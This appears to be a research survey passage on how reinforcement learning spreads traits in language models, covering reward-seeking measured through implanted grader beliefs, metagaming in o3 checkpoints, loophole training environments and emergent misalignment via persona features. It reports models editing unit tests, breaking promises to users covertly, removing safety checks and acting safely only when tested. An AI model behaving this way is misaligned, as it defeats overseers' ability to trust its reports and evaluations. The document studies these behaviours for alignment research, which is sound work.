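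*Physics of RL*, a post that uses a mathematical toy model, describes the intermediate cases in more detail. In the toy model, an AI can get better at earning reward both with the trait and without it, at different speeds, and what it learns in one training environment can transfer to others. If the trait transfers well but the alternative skills are specific to each environment, adding environments favors the trait. In the post's calculations, a rarer trait needs a greater variety of environments to beat the alternatives, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. The post's main example is reward-seeking, in which an AI conditions its behavior on what it believes the grader rewards, but the reasoning applies to any habit that is useful across many tasks. The author calls several of the assumptions unrealistic and has not yet tested the toy model on real training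 runs.

### Rare and absent traits

Selection can only change the frequencies of answers the model already gives. If π(*y*) = 0 for every answer with the trait, then π′(*y*) = 0 for those answers too, however high their reward would be. The binary formula gives the same result, because *p*(1 − *p*) is zero when *p* is zero. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the related point that the reward function can only evaluate the motives the model explores.

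The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is also zero when *p* is 1. If every answer has a trait, there are no alternatives for training to reinforce, so selection can't remove a good habit that is perfectly consistent. It can still remove one that appears in 99.9% of answers. If that habit lowers the success rate by ten percentage points, it would fall to 50% of answers after about 690 updates, given fresh problems and the same step size as before.

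A language model gives almost every possible string of text some probability, so "absent" in practice means too rare to come up during training. If a trait appears in one answer per million and again has a ten-point advantage on fresh problems, the formula predicts that it will reach 50% after about 1,380 updates. But if each update uses 512 sampled answers, about half of all runs would not have produced any examples of the trait by then, so training could not have rewarded it. The formula describes the average over all possible answers, and it predicts poorly when the outcome depends on a few lucky samples.

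Longer runs make such luck more likely. A run the size of Beam's has over 100 million attempts, so a trait that appears once in a million attempts would turn up about 100 times even if training never made it more common.

### Tests of trait hitchhiking

Soubki and colleagues began with a simulation small enough to calculate exactly. It had 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each, and every answer had a fixed hidden quality that determined its chance of earning reward. The researchers gave some answers a trait that was correlated with quality but did not affect the reward. They trained the simulated model for 2,000 updates with GRPO, sampling eight answers to each of 64 prompts at a time.

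The trait became more common when its correlation with quality was positive and less common when it was negative, although the reward function was the same throughout. The Price equation reproduced the curves. If no answer had the trait initially, its frequency stayed at zero. The simulation stores a separate set of probabilities for each prompt, as in the fixed-problem calculation, so training on one prompt cannot affect another.

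#### Following a user's hints

The next experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with half a billion weights. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint, such as a note that another person had suggested option D. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Soubki and colleagues varied how often the training hints were right, from 10% to 90%, and added a control without hints. Each run had 100 updates, each using 16 new questions and eight responses per question. The team repeated every condition with three random seeds.

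To measure sycophancy, the researchers used 512 separate questions, each with two different wrong hints. They compared how often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested it and when the hint suggested another wrong answer. Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. The hints had almost no effect on the control or on models whose training hints had been right 10% or 25% of the time.

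The cutoff makes sense because the example question has four options, so a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess. When hints are right at least 50% of the time, copying them is a good strategy for a model that is bad at arithmetic. So unlike the foxes' ears, the trait itself helped the model earn reward in training, and it became a fault only when the hints stopped being reliable.

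For each update, the researchers estimated the selection term by sampling answers from the old checkpoint and calculating how much more or less likely the new checkpoint was to give the same answers. They added up the estimates over the run and compared the total with direct measurements from separate samples. On average over the seeds, the final total differed from the direct measurement by less than 0.033, on a scale where 1 means the model always follows the hint.

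#### Features inside the network

The other experiment tracked traits in a model's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder breaks this activity down into thousands of features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Soubki and colleagues applied one to layer 12 of Qwen3.5-2B-Base and measured how closely each feature's strength correlated with correct answers before RL. They then followed 15 of the 32,768 features through 20 GRPO updates on GSM8K: the five with the strongest positive correlation, the five with the strongest negative, and five with almost none.

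Training changed only the layers after layer 12, so each feature's response to a given text stayed fixed and the transmission term was zero. Features with a positive initial correlation generally became stronger, and those with a negative one became weaker. Most of the change happened within three to five updates, although the model's accuracy continued to improve. The control features moved temporarily but ended close to where they had started. The estimated change at each update had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured change.

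#### What the close fit means

For a trait that depends only on the text, the Price equation is true by definition, so only sampling error or a mistake in the code could have prevented a close fit. These figures do show that researchers can estimate the selection term accurately from a manageable number of answers, which is useful for monitoring a run. They aren't evidence that anyone can predict the run, because calculating ω requires the checkpoint from after the update. Soubki and colleagues likewise describe the equation as a way of accounting for changes, not as a forecast.

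The initial correlations of the internal features are closer to a prediction, since the researchers measured them before training. They indicated the direction of change fairly well, but not its size or timing. The test was also small. It covered 15 features, most chosen for their extreme correlations, and 20 updates of a model with 2 billion weights.

As a possible remedy, the paper suggests subtracting a penalty from the reward in proportion to the unwanted trait, so that the new reward is *r* − λ*s*. The covariance then becomes

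$$\text{Cov}(s,\, r - \lambda s) = \text{Cov}(s, r) - \lambda\,\text{Var}(s)$$

For a binary trait, this is zero when λ equals *a* − *b*. In the worked example, a penalty of 0.1 would cancel the trait's advantage. A developer would need to know about the trait in advance, detect it reliably, and adjust the penalty as the advantage changed. Any form of the trait that the detector missed would keep its full advantage.

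### What generalization adds

The formula η·Cov(*s*, *r*) assumes that reinforcing one answer has no effect on any other, apart from rescaling. In a neural network, the shared weights break that assumption. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), a paper on how RLVR can reduce the variety of a model's strategies, includes this effect in its update equation. In simplified form, when the model trains on prompt *x*′, the probability of answer *y* to another prompt *x* changes by

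$$\Delta\pi(y|x) \approx \eta\,\pi(y|x)\sum_{y'} \pi(y'|x')\,K(y, y')\,A(y')$$

*A* is again the advantage, this time of a training answer *y*′. The new factor, *K*, is a kernel that measures how strongly reinforcing *y*′ raises the probability of *y*. It is large if both answers depend on the weights in similar ways, close to zero if they are unrelated, and negative if making one more likely makes the other less likely.

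To find the effect on a trait, multiply both sides by *s*(*y*) and add up over all answers to *x*:

$$\Delta \mathbb{E}[s] \approx \eta\,\text{Cov}(g, r), \qquad g(y') = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\,s(y)\,K(y, y')$$

Here *g* replaces the trait score *s*. It measures how much reinforcing a training answer increases the trait in answers to the other prompt, so the rewarded answers don't need to show the trait themselves. If reinforcing an answer could affect only that answer, *g* would equal *s*, and the new formula would reduce to the original.

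The experiment with hints illustrates the difference. Every hint in the evaluation was wrong, so any answer that followed one was incorrect. The covariance between following hints and being correct was therefore negative, and the simple formula, applied to the evaluation questions alone, would have predicted less hint-following. Instead, the model came to follow hints almost every time, because it had carried the habit over from training questions where hints were often right. The Price equation still held, since ω on the evaluation questions included whatever the model had carried over.

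Generalization can also produce a trait that appears in none of the training answers. Soubki and colleagues cite work in which a model that learned to hack its rewards later showed broader misconduct outside the training task. Imitation training can have similar effects. Google DeepMind gives subliminal learning as one possible explanation for the blackmail that remained after filtering. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though those outputs are unrelated to the trait. This happens only if both models started from the same weights.

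Different internal causes can also produce identical answers in training. A model might report a failed test because it has a general habit of honesty, or because it has learned that this particular grader checks for such reports. Identical answers earn identical rewards, so training cannot select for one cause over the other. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* therefore predicts a model's motives from how strongly training selects for the behavior each motive causes and how likely the motive was to begin with. It uses the term "cognitive pattern" for any computation inside a model that influences its actions. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, argues that describing models in these terms could give alignment research a better foundation, since the descriptions may match what training changes.

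Nobody can yet write down *K* for a frontier model and calculate which traits a reward will affect. Brown and Young (2026) note in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that the field lacks a principled account of how an RL agent's training history determines its behavior in new situations. They studied the problem empirically, with more than 100 sequences of training tasks and over 250 unfamiliar test environments.

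A selection term can show that a trait is spreading without identifying which part of the training is responsible. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) addresses this problem with Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The team, which includes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, reports that it verified the framework empirically across RL pipelines. The aim is to find the pressures that favor misaligned traits, so that developers can change those pressures instead of suppressing the traits they produce. Apollo Research also hopes that measurements will settle some of the arguments about why traits spread, which have so far been mostly qualitative.

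*Physics of RL* proposes starting with small, purpose-built language models, where researchers can measure or even set a trait's initial frequency, its advantage, and how well it transfers between tasks. If a simple equation predicts the outcome in these models, researchers can try to measure the same quantities in a frontier training run.

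## Does reinforcement learning teach a model to work for its grader?

RL on many kinds of tasks may favor habits that help on most of them. One such habit is working out what the grader rewards and then supplying it, which helps on almost any scored task.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it has some internal picture of its grader and acts on its beliefs about what earns a good score. "Grader" here includes the scorer of an evaluation and a monitor that checks the model after release. The accompanying blog post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from a late checkpoint of the o3 run. The user asked for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained what looked like stray metadata about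 a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

### Reward-seeking and reward hacking

Reward-seeking and reward hacking often go together, but a model can show either without the other. A model that learns to label difficult tests so that the testing software skips them is reward hacking, but this could be a simple learned response that uses no information about a grader. A reward-seeking model may do honest work as long as it predicts that honest work will score best.

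A high score also isn't enough to show reward-seeking. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an RL agent learned to circle endlessly and crash into targets for points instead of finishing the race. The researchers don't count this as reward-seeking, because the agent wasn't aware that it was being trained or graded.

### Why the two motives look alike

One coding model might try to write the code its developers want, while another tries to write whatever code the grader will accept. If the grader accepts only correct code, both models write the same code, so training can't favor either. If the grader sometimes accepts bad code, the reward-seeking model can get more reward. Training therefore either doesn't affect reward-seeking or encourages it, except when the model misjudges its grader.

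When a model learns a false association between two things, developers can usually correct it by adding training examples in which one occurs without the other. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level, and the agent learned to run right rather than to seek the coin. Moving the coin around during training should fix that, because running right would then earn less reward. The same approach may fail against reward-seeking, because developers have to score any examples they add, and a reward-seeking model pursues the score itself.

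Evaluations have a similar weakness. A reward-seeking model that recognises an alignment test can score well by giving the answers it expects to be rewarded. When a safety score rises during RL, as Olmo 3's did, the cause could in principle be better values or a better idea of what safety graders reward, and we can't determine which from the score alone.

### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

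Researchers can search a model's written reasoning for mentions of a grader, but the model can act on a belief about the grader without writing it down. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two checkpoints from the o3 run reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

Researchers can also test whether a model works for its grader by stating the grader's preference in the prompt and seeing if the model follows it. But capable models may recognise that they are being tested. In one transcript, a model sided with the user because it expected graders to reward that.

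Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the beliefs through training. They used synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which trains a model on generated documents written as though some claim were true. The claims concerned three choices of coding style that have no right answer: whether to build a list with a list comprehension (a compact one-line expression) or a longer for-loop, whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether code should handle errors gracefully or stop at once.

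To test comprehensions, the researchers described a world in which OpenAI's automatic grader prefers them, and a language model expanded the description into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. A matching set described users who prefer for-loops. One copy of the checkpoint trained on both sets, about 20 million tokens in total, and a second copy trained on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents described what graders and users prefer but not how AI models behave, because the copies might have imitated any behavior they read about. Both copies then did the same coding tasks, and the researchers counted how often each used comprehensions.

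Let *f* be the feature of interest, ¬*f* its opposite, *G* the grader, and *D* the other authority, in this case the users. The grader gap is

$$\text{Grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

*R* is the share of a copy's answers that have the feature. The first term comes from the copy that learned that the grader prefers *f* and the other authority prefers ¬*f*, and the second comes from the copy that learned the reverse.

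Early experiments showed why the documents had to include a second authority. When the researchers changed models' beliefs about only one authority, the models shifted by about the same amount whichever authority it was. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law favored comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and started using comprehensions. A model that tries to help its users could likewise infer that users want whatever the grader rewards, unless it has also learned that users want the opposite.

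A rough linear model makes the comparison clearer. Suppose that a preference for *f* raises its rate by *g* if the grader holds it and by *d* if the other authority does, and that a preference for ¬*f* lowers the rate by the same amounts. If the baseline rate is *b*, the gap is

$$(b + g - d) - (b - g + d) = 2(g - d)$$

Anything that affects both copies equally, such as reading so much about comprehensions, is part of *b* and cancels out. The gap is a relative measure, so a gap of zero could mean that the model ignores both authorities or that it gives them equal weight.

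When averaging over several tests, the researchers replaced each rate with its log-odds. A rate that starts close to 0% or 100% has little room to move, and log-odds correct for this.

### Four checkpoints from the o3 run

The team applied the method to four checkpoints from the o3 run, ranging from early to late and all without safety training. The documents covered the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law on coding style. Testing every pair of these authorities with all three style choices in both directions took 36 finetuned copies of each checkpoint.

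The copies then completed 14 coding evaluations. Ten set the programming task in a fraught situation, such as one where the model could disable a compliance monitor, but the researchers scored only the code's style.

On average, the grader gap grew over the run against all three of the other authorities. For each, the estimated probability that the gap was larger at the last checkpoint than at the first rounds to 1.000. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, although the one between users and EU law probably grew too (probability 0.98). Results varied between tests. For example, the grader gap clearly grew on short Python tasks, but the gap between grader and user probably shrank on coding tasks that included a moral dilemma.

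The small changes elsewhere don't prove that the effect is specific to the grader. If later checkpoints responded more strongly to all the documents, both *g* and *d* would increase. That would widen any existing grader gap but leave the gap between two equally weighted authorities at zero, which is close to what the researchers observed.

The researchers tested several explanations of this kind. When asked directly, every checkpoint recalled the grader's preference almost perfectly, so the later checkpoints had not simply learned the documents better. But later checkpoints mentioned the documents' claims more often while they worked. In the ten added evaluations, the share of responses that mentioned the claims rose from about 1% to 11% among the fifth of responses with the longest reasoning.

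The grader gap still grew when the team kept only responses that recalled the claims correctly, but this is a weak check. On each of the ten added evaluations, the team discarded nearly 99% or more of the earliest checkpoint's responses. On the original four, almost all the mentions were of the grader. Thinking about the grader more often than about users may itself be part of reward-seeking, so better recall isn't a wholly separate explanation.

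### Two tests of honesty

Coding style has no moral importance, so the researchers also wrote documents about honesty, describing agents that could finish a task only by breaking a rule. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task covertly while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. Both then took the coding test in which the model must promise a supervisor not to use the tool the task requires.

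| Checkpoint | Broke promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap (percentage points) | Gap (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's original rate, so the main change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. This is partly good news, because the checkpoint mostly kept its promise when it believed honesty would be rewarded. But this honesty depends on a belief about the grader and might disappear if the model concluded that nobody was checking. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often after reading either set of documents. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made promise-keeping more prominent.

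In one transcript that the researchers selected, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, made the promise, and broke it without telling the user.

A second test pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports. Again, beliefs about the grader had little effect on the early checkpoint and a large effect on the late one.

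Each rate comes from a single finetuned copy, so chance differences between training runs could have affected it. The team repeated one of the style experiments five times on a smaller model, and the final rates ranged only from 82% to 86%, but the five runs shared most of their documents, so the true variation is probably larger.

### Models with known tendencies

The team checked whether the grader gap measures what it should by trying the method on models whose tendencies they knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favored the authority it was trained to please over all the others.

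On the other three evaluations, however, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think their training was too weak to overcome the original model's lean towards the grader. That is plausible, since the trained version's gap had moved towards users compared with the original's. The result also suggests that the method is better at comparing two versions of a model than at judging one version by itself.

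Redwood Research provided two models that had learned to cheat during RLVR, which allowed a more independent test. The grader ran unit tests, and both models had discovered that they could edit the test files. The team measured how often the models used comprehensions in short Python tasks. The grader gap, averaged over the three other authorities, was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat.

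The result was weaker for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from another developer, whose gap rose from 2 points to 15. This fits Redwood Research's impression that Kimi had learned the cheating less thoroughly. The documents described OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may also have less influence on a model that OpenAI didn't train. The documents never mentioned the particular tricks the models had learned, so learning to cheat seems to have made both models more responsive to graders in general.

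### Reasoning about graders without cheating

The o3 run shows that a model can become more reward-seeking without much successful cheating. Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied part of that run in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, March 2026) and found that the observed rate of successful reward hacking stayed very low across the training environments.

Metagaming is the researchers' term for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario in the prompt. It became more common during this run on both alignment and capabilities tests, even in some cases where the reasoning had not become longer. Reward-seeking also rose, but it isn't the same as metagaming, because a model can think about its grader and then ignore it.

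Another developer's models show related signs. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor that reads the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled RL episodes.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya also compared the late checkpoint with the o3 model that OpenAI released after safety training. Safety training did not reliably remove metagaming. On the test that involved falsifying logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of responses and misconduct from 95.2% to 0.7%. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. On a test that gave the model a reason to underperform deliberately, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misconduct from 1.7% to 10.8%. Even where metagaming almost vanished, the researchers couldn't tell whether the model had stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped writing about it.

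The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so they can't show whether capabilities training makes an already aligned model more reward-seeking. The only hint of an answer comes from the same researchers, who mention in a passage quoted in a discussion of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* that reasoning about the reward process also increased when models received further capabilities training after safety training. They had not investigated this in depth. A commenter on *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* guesses that reward-centred motives currently overpower differences in character training in all models. Researchers could test that guess by measuring the grader gap in models with different character training.

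### What the grader gap leaves open

The evidence for a rising grader gap comes from one RL run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. It also comes from finetuned copies, not the original checkpoints. The researchers assume that the documents changed only the intended beliefs, but they didn't compare the copies with the originals on a broad range of unrelated prompts. A small gap is especially hard to interpret, because a model may have learned what the grader prefers but fail to recall it during a complicated task. More capable models may also learn to recognise beliefs implanted in this way.

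The method also can't show why a model pursues reward. The model might seek the grader's approval as an end in itself, or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals or gaining influence later. Both motives produce the same grader gap as long as the model believes a grader is present.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that a model whose only goal is reward for its current actions generally shares no goal with other copies of itself. According to the paper, such models are more likely than schemers (models that behave well in order to pursue a hidden goal later) and easier to defend against. The paper still predicts an enormous risk if they become vastly more capable than people.

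### Training environments with deliberate loopholes

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (ICML 2026) examines how models learn to cheat. The researchers built four training environments with different loopholes and did not tell the models to exploit them. In one, a model could gain by behaving safely only when the situation looked like a test. Another used an automatic metric that a model could satisfy by copying text. A third let the model tamper with the field containing the score. The fourth relied on the model's assessment of its own answers, so a model could gain by overstating how often they were correct.

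Models often learned to use the loopholes. In some cases, their ordinary task performance stayed the same or improved, so a developer who monitored only that performance would not have noticed the problem. The shortcuts carried over to other settings only to a limited extent. These experiments studied reward hacking and did not manipulate the models' beliefs about the grader, so the models may have learned specific tricks without becoming reward-seeking in general.

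The researchers also compared RL with distillation, here meaning SFT on the outputs of a model that had already learned the shortcuts. The student models learned the shortcuts too, but in several cases a shortcut was more persistent in models that had learned it through RL than in those that had learned it through SFT.

This is compatible with *RL's Razor*, where RL changed models less than imitation did. *RL's Razor* measured how much of a model's earlier skill survived, whereas persistence is how long a new habit lasts. A model could change very little overall and still keep its new habit. If the persistence result holds for larger models, a shortcut the model discovered for itself may be harder to remove with alignment training after RL than one it copied.

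Training on exploitable tasks can also lead a model to misbehave outside those tasks. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) found that models can learn to cheat even after training on written principles that forbid gaming evaluations.

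## When does later training change the whole persona rather than one habit?

A model that learns to cheat on programming tests may learn only that trick, or it may also start deceiving users about other things. The selection term explains how the trick spreads, and shared weights explain why training on one task can affect others, but we can't predict from either which other behaviors will change. According to one theory, behaviors tend to change together when the same kind of character would show them all.

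### Training data as evidence about a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out this theory in *The Persona Selection Model* and credit it to many earlier writers. In pretraining, a base model learns to predict the words of a huge number of people and fictional characters, which requires learning something about how they think. Post-training then selects one character and refines it. Marks and colleagues call this character the Assistant and argue that its traits largely determine how the AI product behaves.

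On this view, every further training example is evidence about the Assistant. Training a model to give response *y* to prompt *x* makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would answer *x* with *y*. The strictest version of the theory treats finetuning as Bayes' rule:

$$P(c\,|\,x,y) \propto P(c)\,P(y\,|\,x,c)$$

*P*(*c*) is the model's weight on character *c* before the example, and the last factor is the probability that *c* would give that response. Marks and colleagues consider this version somewhat too strong, but it makes the reasoning easy to follow.

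Suppose a model gives 99% of its weight to a careful engineer and 1% to a saboteur. The engineer writes insecure code 5% of the time and the saboteur 80%. Each insecure training example multiplies the odds of the saboteur by 16, so the saboteur has 72% of the weight after two examples and 98% after three. The model also becomes more likely to do other things a saboteur would do. If the prompts had asked for insecure code, both characters would have written it, and the odds would have stayed the same. Experiments with inoculation prompting, which rewrites the training prompts to request the bad behavior, fit this prediction. Models trained on insecure code this way did not become broadly misaligned.

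The theory is a guess about the kernel *K* in the earlier formula for generalization. Reinforcing one answer should make other answers more likely if the same character would give them.

The predicted effect of capabilities training therefore depends on what kind of person would be likely to write the rewarded answers. A kind mathematician and a cruel one are about equally likely to write a correct proof, so training on proofs should barely affect the Assistant's values, although it might make the Assistant's manner drier. A dishonest programmer is more likely than an honest one to pass tests by editing them, so training on the same tasks could damage the persona if the grader rewards such edits but leave it intact if the grader rejects them.

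Some evidence for the theory comes from inside the networks. Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually still work after post-training, which suggests that most of the model's concepts survive. Researchers have also found that, even before post-training, models' internal activity contains a direction that separates the Assistant from less Assistant-like characters. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports a similar result for emotions, which simple classifiers could detect in both base and instruction-tuned models. But Marks and colleagues warn that concepts carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers would overestimate how many concepts carry over.

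### Narrow bad advice and broad misconduct

The theory could also explain emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior leads to broad misconduct. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they finetuned GPT-4o on insecure code and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the experiment to bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They finetuned copies of GPT-4o on each set and asked every copy 44 test questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They used a grader model to count the answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

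Training GPT-4o on any of the sets of wrong answers made it misaligned, while training it on correct answers didn't. A copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

RL had a similar effect. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with graders that rewarded insecure code or inaccurate advice on health, law or cars. Misalignment grew as training continued, although later checkpoints were also less coherent. Because RL gives the model a score rather than examples to copy, the researchers suspect that training drew on a general idea of misconduct the model already had. Some of the trained models referred to a different persona in their written reasoning, such as a "bad boy persona".

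Earlier safety training made more difference under RL than under SFT. Under RL, a version of o3-mini without safety training became much more misaligned than the ordinary version, whereas under SFT, GPT-4o became about equally misaligned with and without it. A possible reason, based on the selection formula, is that a safety-trained model rarely gives malicious answers for RL to reinforce. A good persona may therefore offer some protection against later RL, but not complete protection, since the safety-trained o3-mini also became misaligned.

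### The persona features

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the base model's activity. They looked for features that became more active after training on bad data, then raised or lowered those features' activity to see which affected misconduct.

OpenAI calls the feature with the strongest effect the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, including war criminals and fictional villains. Increasing it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and reducing it made the misaligned copies behave better. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that reducing the feature almost eliminated misalignment in the copy trained on insecure code but not in the one trained on bad legal information.

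Several of the other influential features relate to sarcasm and were more active in models trained on obviously wrong advice. These models also gave more absurd answers. Training on different bad datasets therefore seems to produce somewhat different characters rather than a single evil one.

These experiments support the persona explanation well, because the features came from the base model and changing them changed the misconduct. But the experiments used brief finetuning on deliberately bad data. Wang and colleagues note that a long post-training run could alter a model's internal activity enough to require other tools.

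### Cheating on programming tasks

A smaller experiment in the same paper is closer to real capabilities training. It compared two copies of a model from the o3-mini family, both trained with RL on the same kinds of programming tasks. One copy had a grader that missed changes to the unit tests, and by the end of training that copy cheated about 80% of the time. The other had a stricter grader and almost never tried to cheat.

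Both copies scored 0% on the 44-question misalignment test. But when a question required a tool the model didn't have, the cheating copy was more likely to answer confidently anyway. These false answers became more common during training in the cheating copy and less common in the other. The cheating copy was also more likely to remove safety checks that got in the way of its objective.

Since the main difference between the runs was the grader, this is good evidence that the programming tasks alone did not cause the dishonesty. The effect was broader than a single habit, because the dishonesty spread to new situations, but narrower than a change of the whole persona, because it came without the general malice that bad advice had produced. We can't tell from one pair of RL runs how typical this is.

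### What retraining restored

Wang and colleagues also tried to realign a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 insecure coding answers. Further training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment to 0.1%, and training on a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

The recovery was less complete than it looks from those figures. On a wider range of tests, every kind of misconduct became less common, but some kinds were still above their original level after 180 training steps. The model retrained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Good data from another subject had apparently suppressed the malicious character without fully removing the habit of writing insecure code that had brought it out. A developer who adds a little alignment training after RL could likewise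 end up with a model that answers general questions well but still uses a learned shortcut in coding tasks.

### Training on correct answers

The theory predicts that training on correct answers to ordinary questions will have little effect on values. Wang and colleagues found no misalignment after training on synthetic correct answers, but other results fit the prediction less well.

In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) finetuned small instruction-tuned models on mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity. They compared six training methods and gave the models questionnaires about the Dark Triad of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Agreement with Dark Triad statements generally rose with more training. The increase was clear under SFT and DPO at 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, but wasn't statistically significant under a KL penalty or under ORPO, which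 combines SFT with preference pairs. Inoculation prompting, which prevents emergent misalignment, didn't prevent this drift.

That could mean harmless data slowly change the Assistant's character, but questionnaires don't predict behavior well, and other kinds of damage could produce similar scores. When Wang and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on human-written answers and code, including good examples, some copies began to give misaligned answers after only 5 to 10 steps. Those copies had also become incoherent, and the toxic persona feature was not very active, so their lower alignment scores probably didn't reflect a new character.

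### Habits that belong to no character

Long RL might instead create habits that don't belong to any human-like character. Networks that start from random weights have learned through RL to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without any human examples. They pursue a goal skilfully with no characters from pretraining to draw on. A language model trained with RL for long enough might develop similar mechanisms alongside the Assistant character.

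Marks and colleagues discuss several forms this could take. In the most extreme, the network has alien goals and only pretends to be the Assistant. In a milder one, RL creates a simple mechanism for choosing between characters. A model trained to keep users engaged might switch to whichever character holds their attention, even if no single character has that goal.

They also give two reasons to expect characters to remain important. Post-training may mostly bring out abilities the base model already has, and adapting an existing character is probably easier than building new goal-directed machinery. The evidence for the first reason is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar ciphers, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. They expect this reason to weaken as post-training grows, but the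 theory did not seem to them to become less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

Some effects of post-training extend beyond the Assistant's own words. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message rather than write as the Assistant. The message said that a coin flip would decide whether the user asked about a harmless probability problem or for help with poisoning a city's water. The model gave the harmless outcome a probability of 88% and the harmful one 1%. Over many such tests, its base model usually gave each outcome about 50%. The Assistant's preferences may have spread to the other characters it writes, or the network may have acquired preferences of its own.

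#### Unreadable reasoning

Models' written reasoning gives more direct evidence of something unlike a human character. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) quotes a passage from GPT-5's reasoning that contains the phrase "Ear illusions" among stray quotation marks. It also cites a 2025 study by Jose, which found that models performed considerably worse without the unreadable parts of their reasoning, so those parts seem to be useful to the model.

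Sullivan and Koller prove that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) permits unlimited drift from human language, whereas supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does not. RLVR's reward depends only on the final answer, so the reasoning before it can change in any way that keeps the answer correct. SFT trains the model's reasoning to resemble a fixed set of texts.

The proof describes what the reward allows, which may differ from what happens in training. *RL's Razor* found that RL moved models less than SFT did. Sullivan and Koller's experiments suggest a way to reconcile these results. In them, RLVR caused more language drift than SFT specifically on new kinds of task, where the base model couldn't already produce the required reasoning. RL may change a model less when it can reinforce existing solutions than when it has to find new ones.

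They also prove that any limit on drift limits the achievable reward, but this result is weaker than it sounds. They measure drift by the KL divergence from human language to the model, counting the reasoning and the answer together. Because people sometimes give wrong answers, a model that never did would have infinite drift by this measure, even if it wrote flawless English. DeepSeek's R1 work provides better evidence for a trade-off, since a penalty for mixing languages made the reasoning more readable but reduced performance.

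Strange language in a model's reasoning also doesn't necessarily mean that the model has strange values. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether their theory applies to written reasoning, since a model may not treat it as part of the Assistant's behavior. The Assistant's answers could remain honest even if the reasoning became unreadable, although people would find that honesty harder to check.

#### What would tell the accounts apart

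If RL selects among characters, separately trained copies of a model should develop familiar combinations of traits. Features from the base model should predict these combinations, and reducing those features should reverse them. If RL builds new habits, each copy should develop a different, odder combination that the base model's features don't explain. Sullivan and Koller found that language drifted differently in each RLVR run, even with the same starting model and data, but nobody has shown the same for values.

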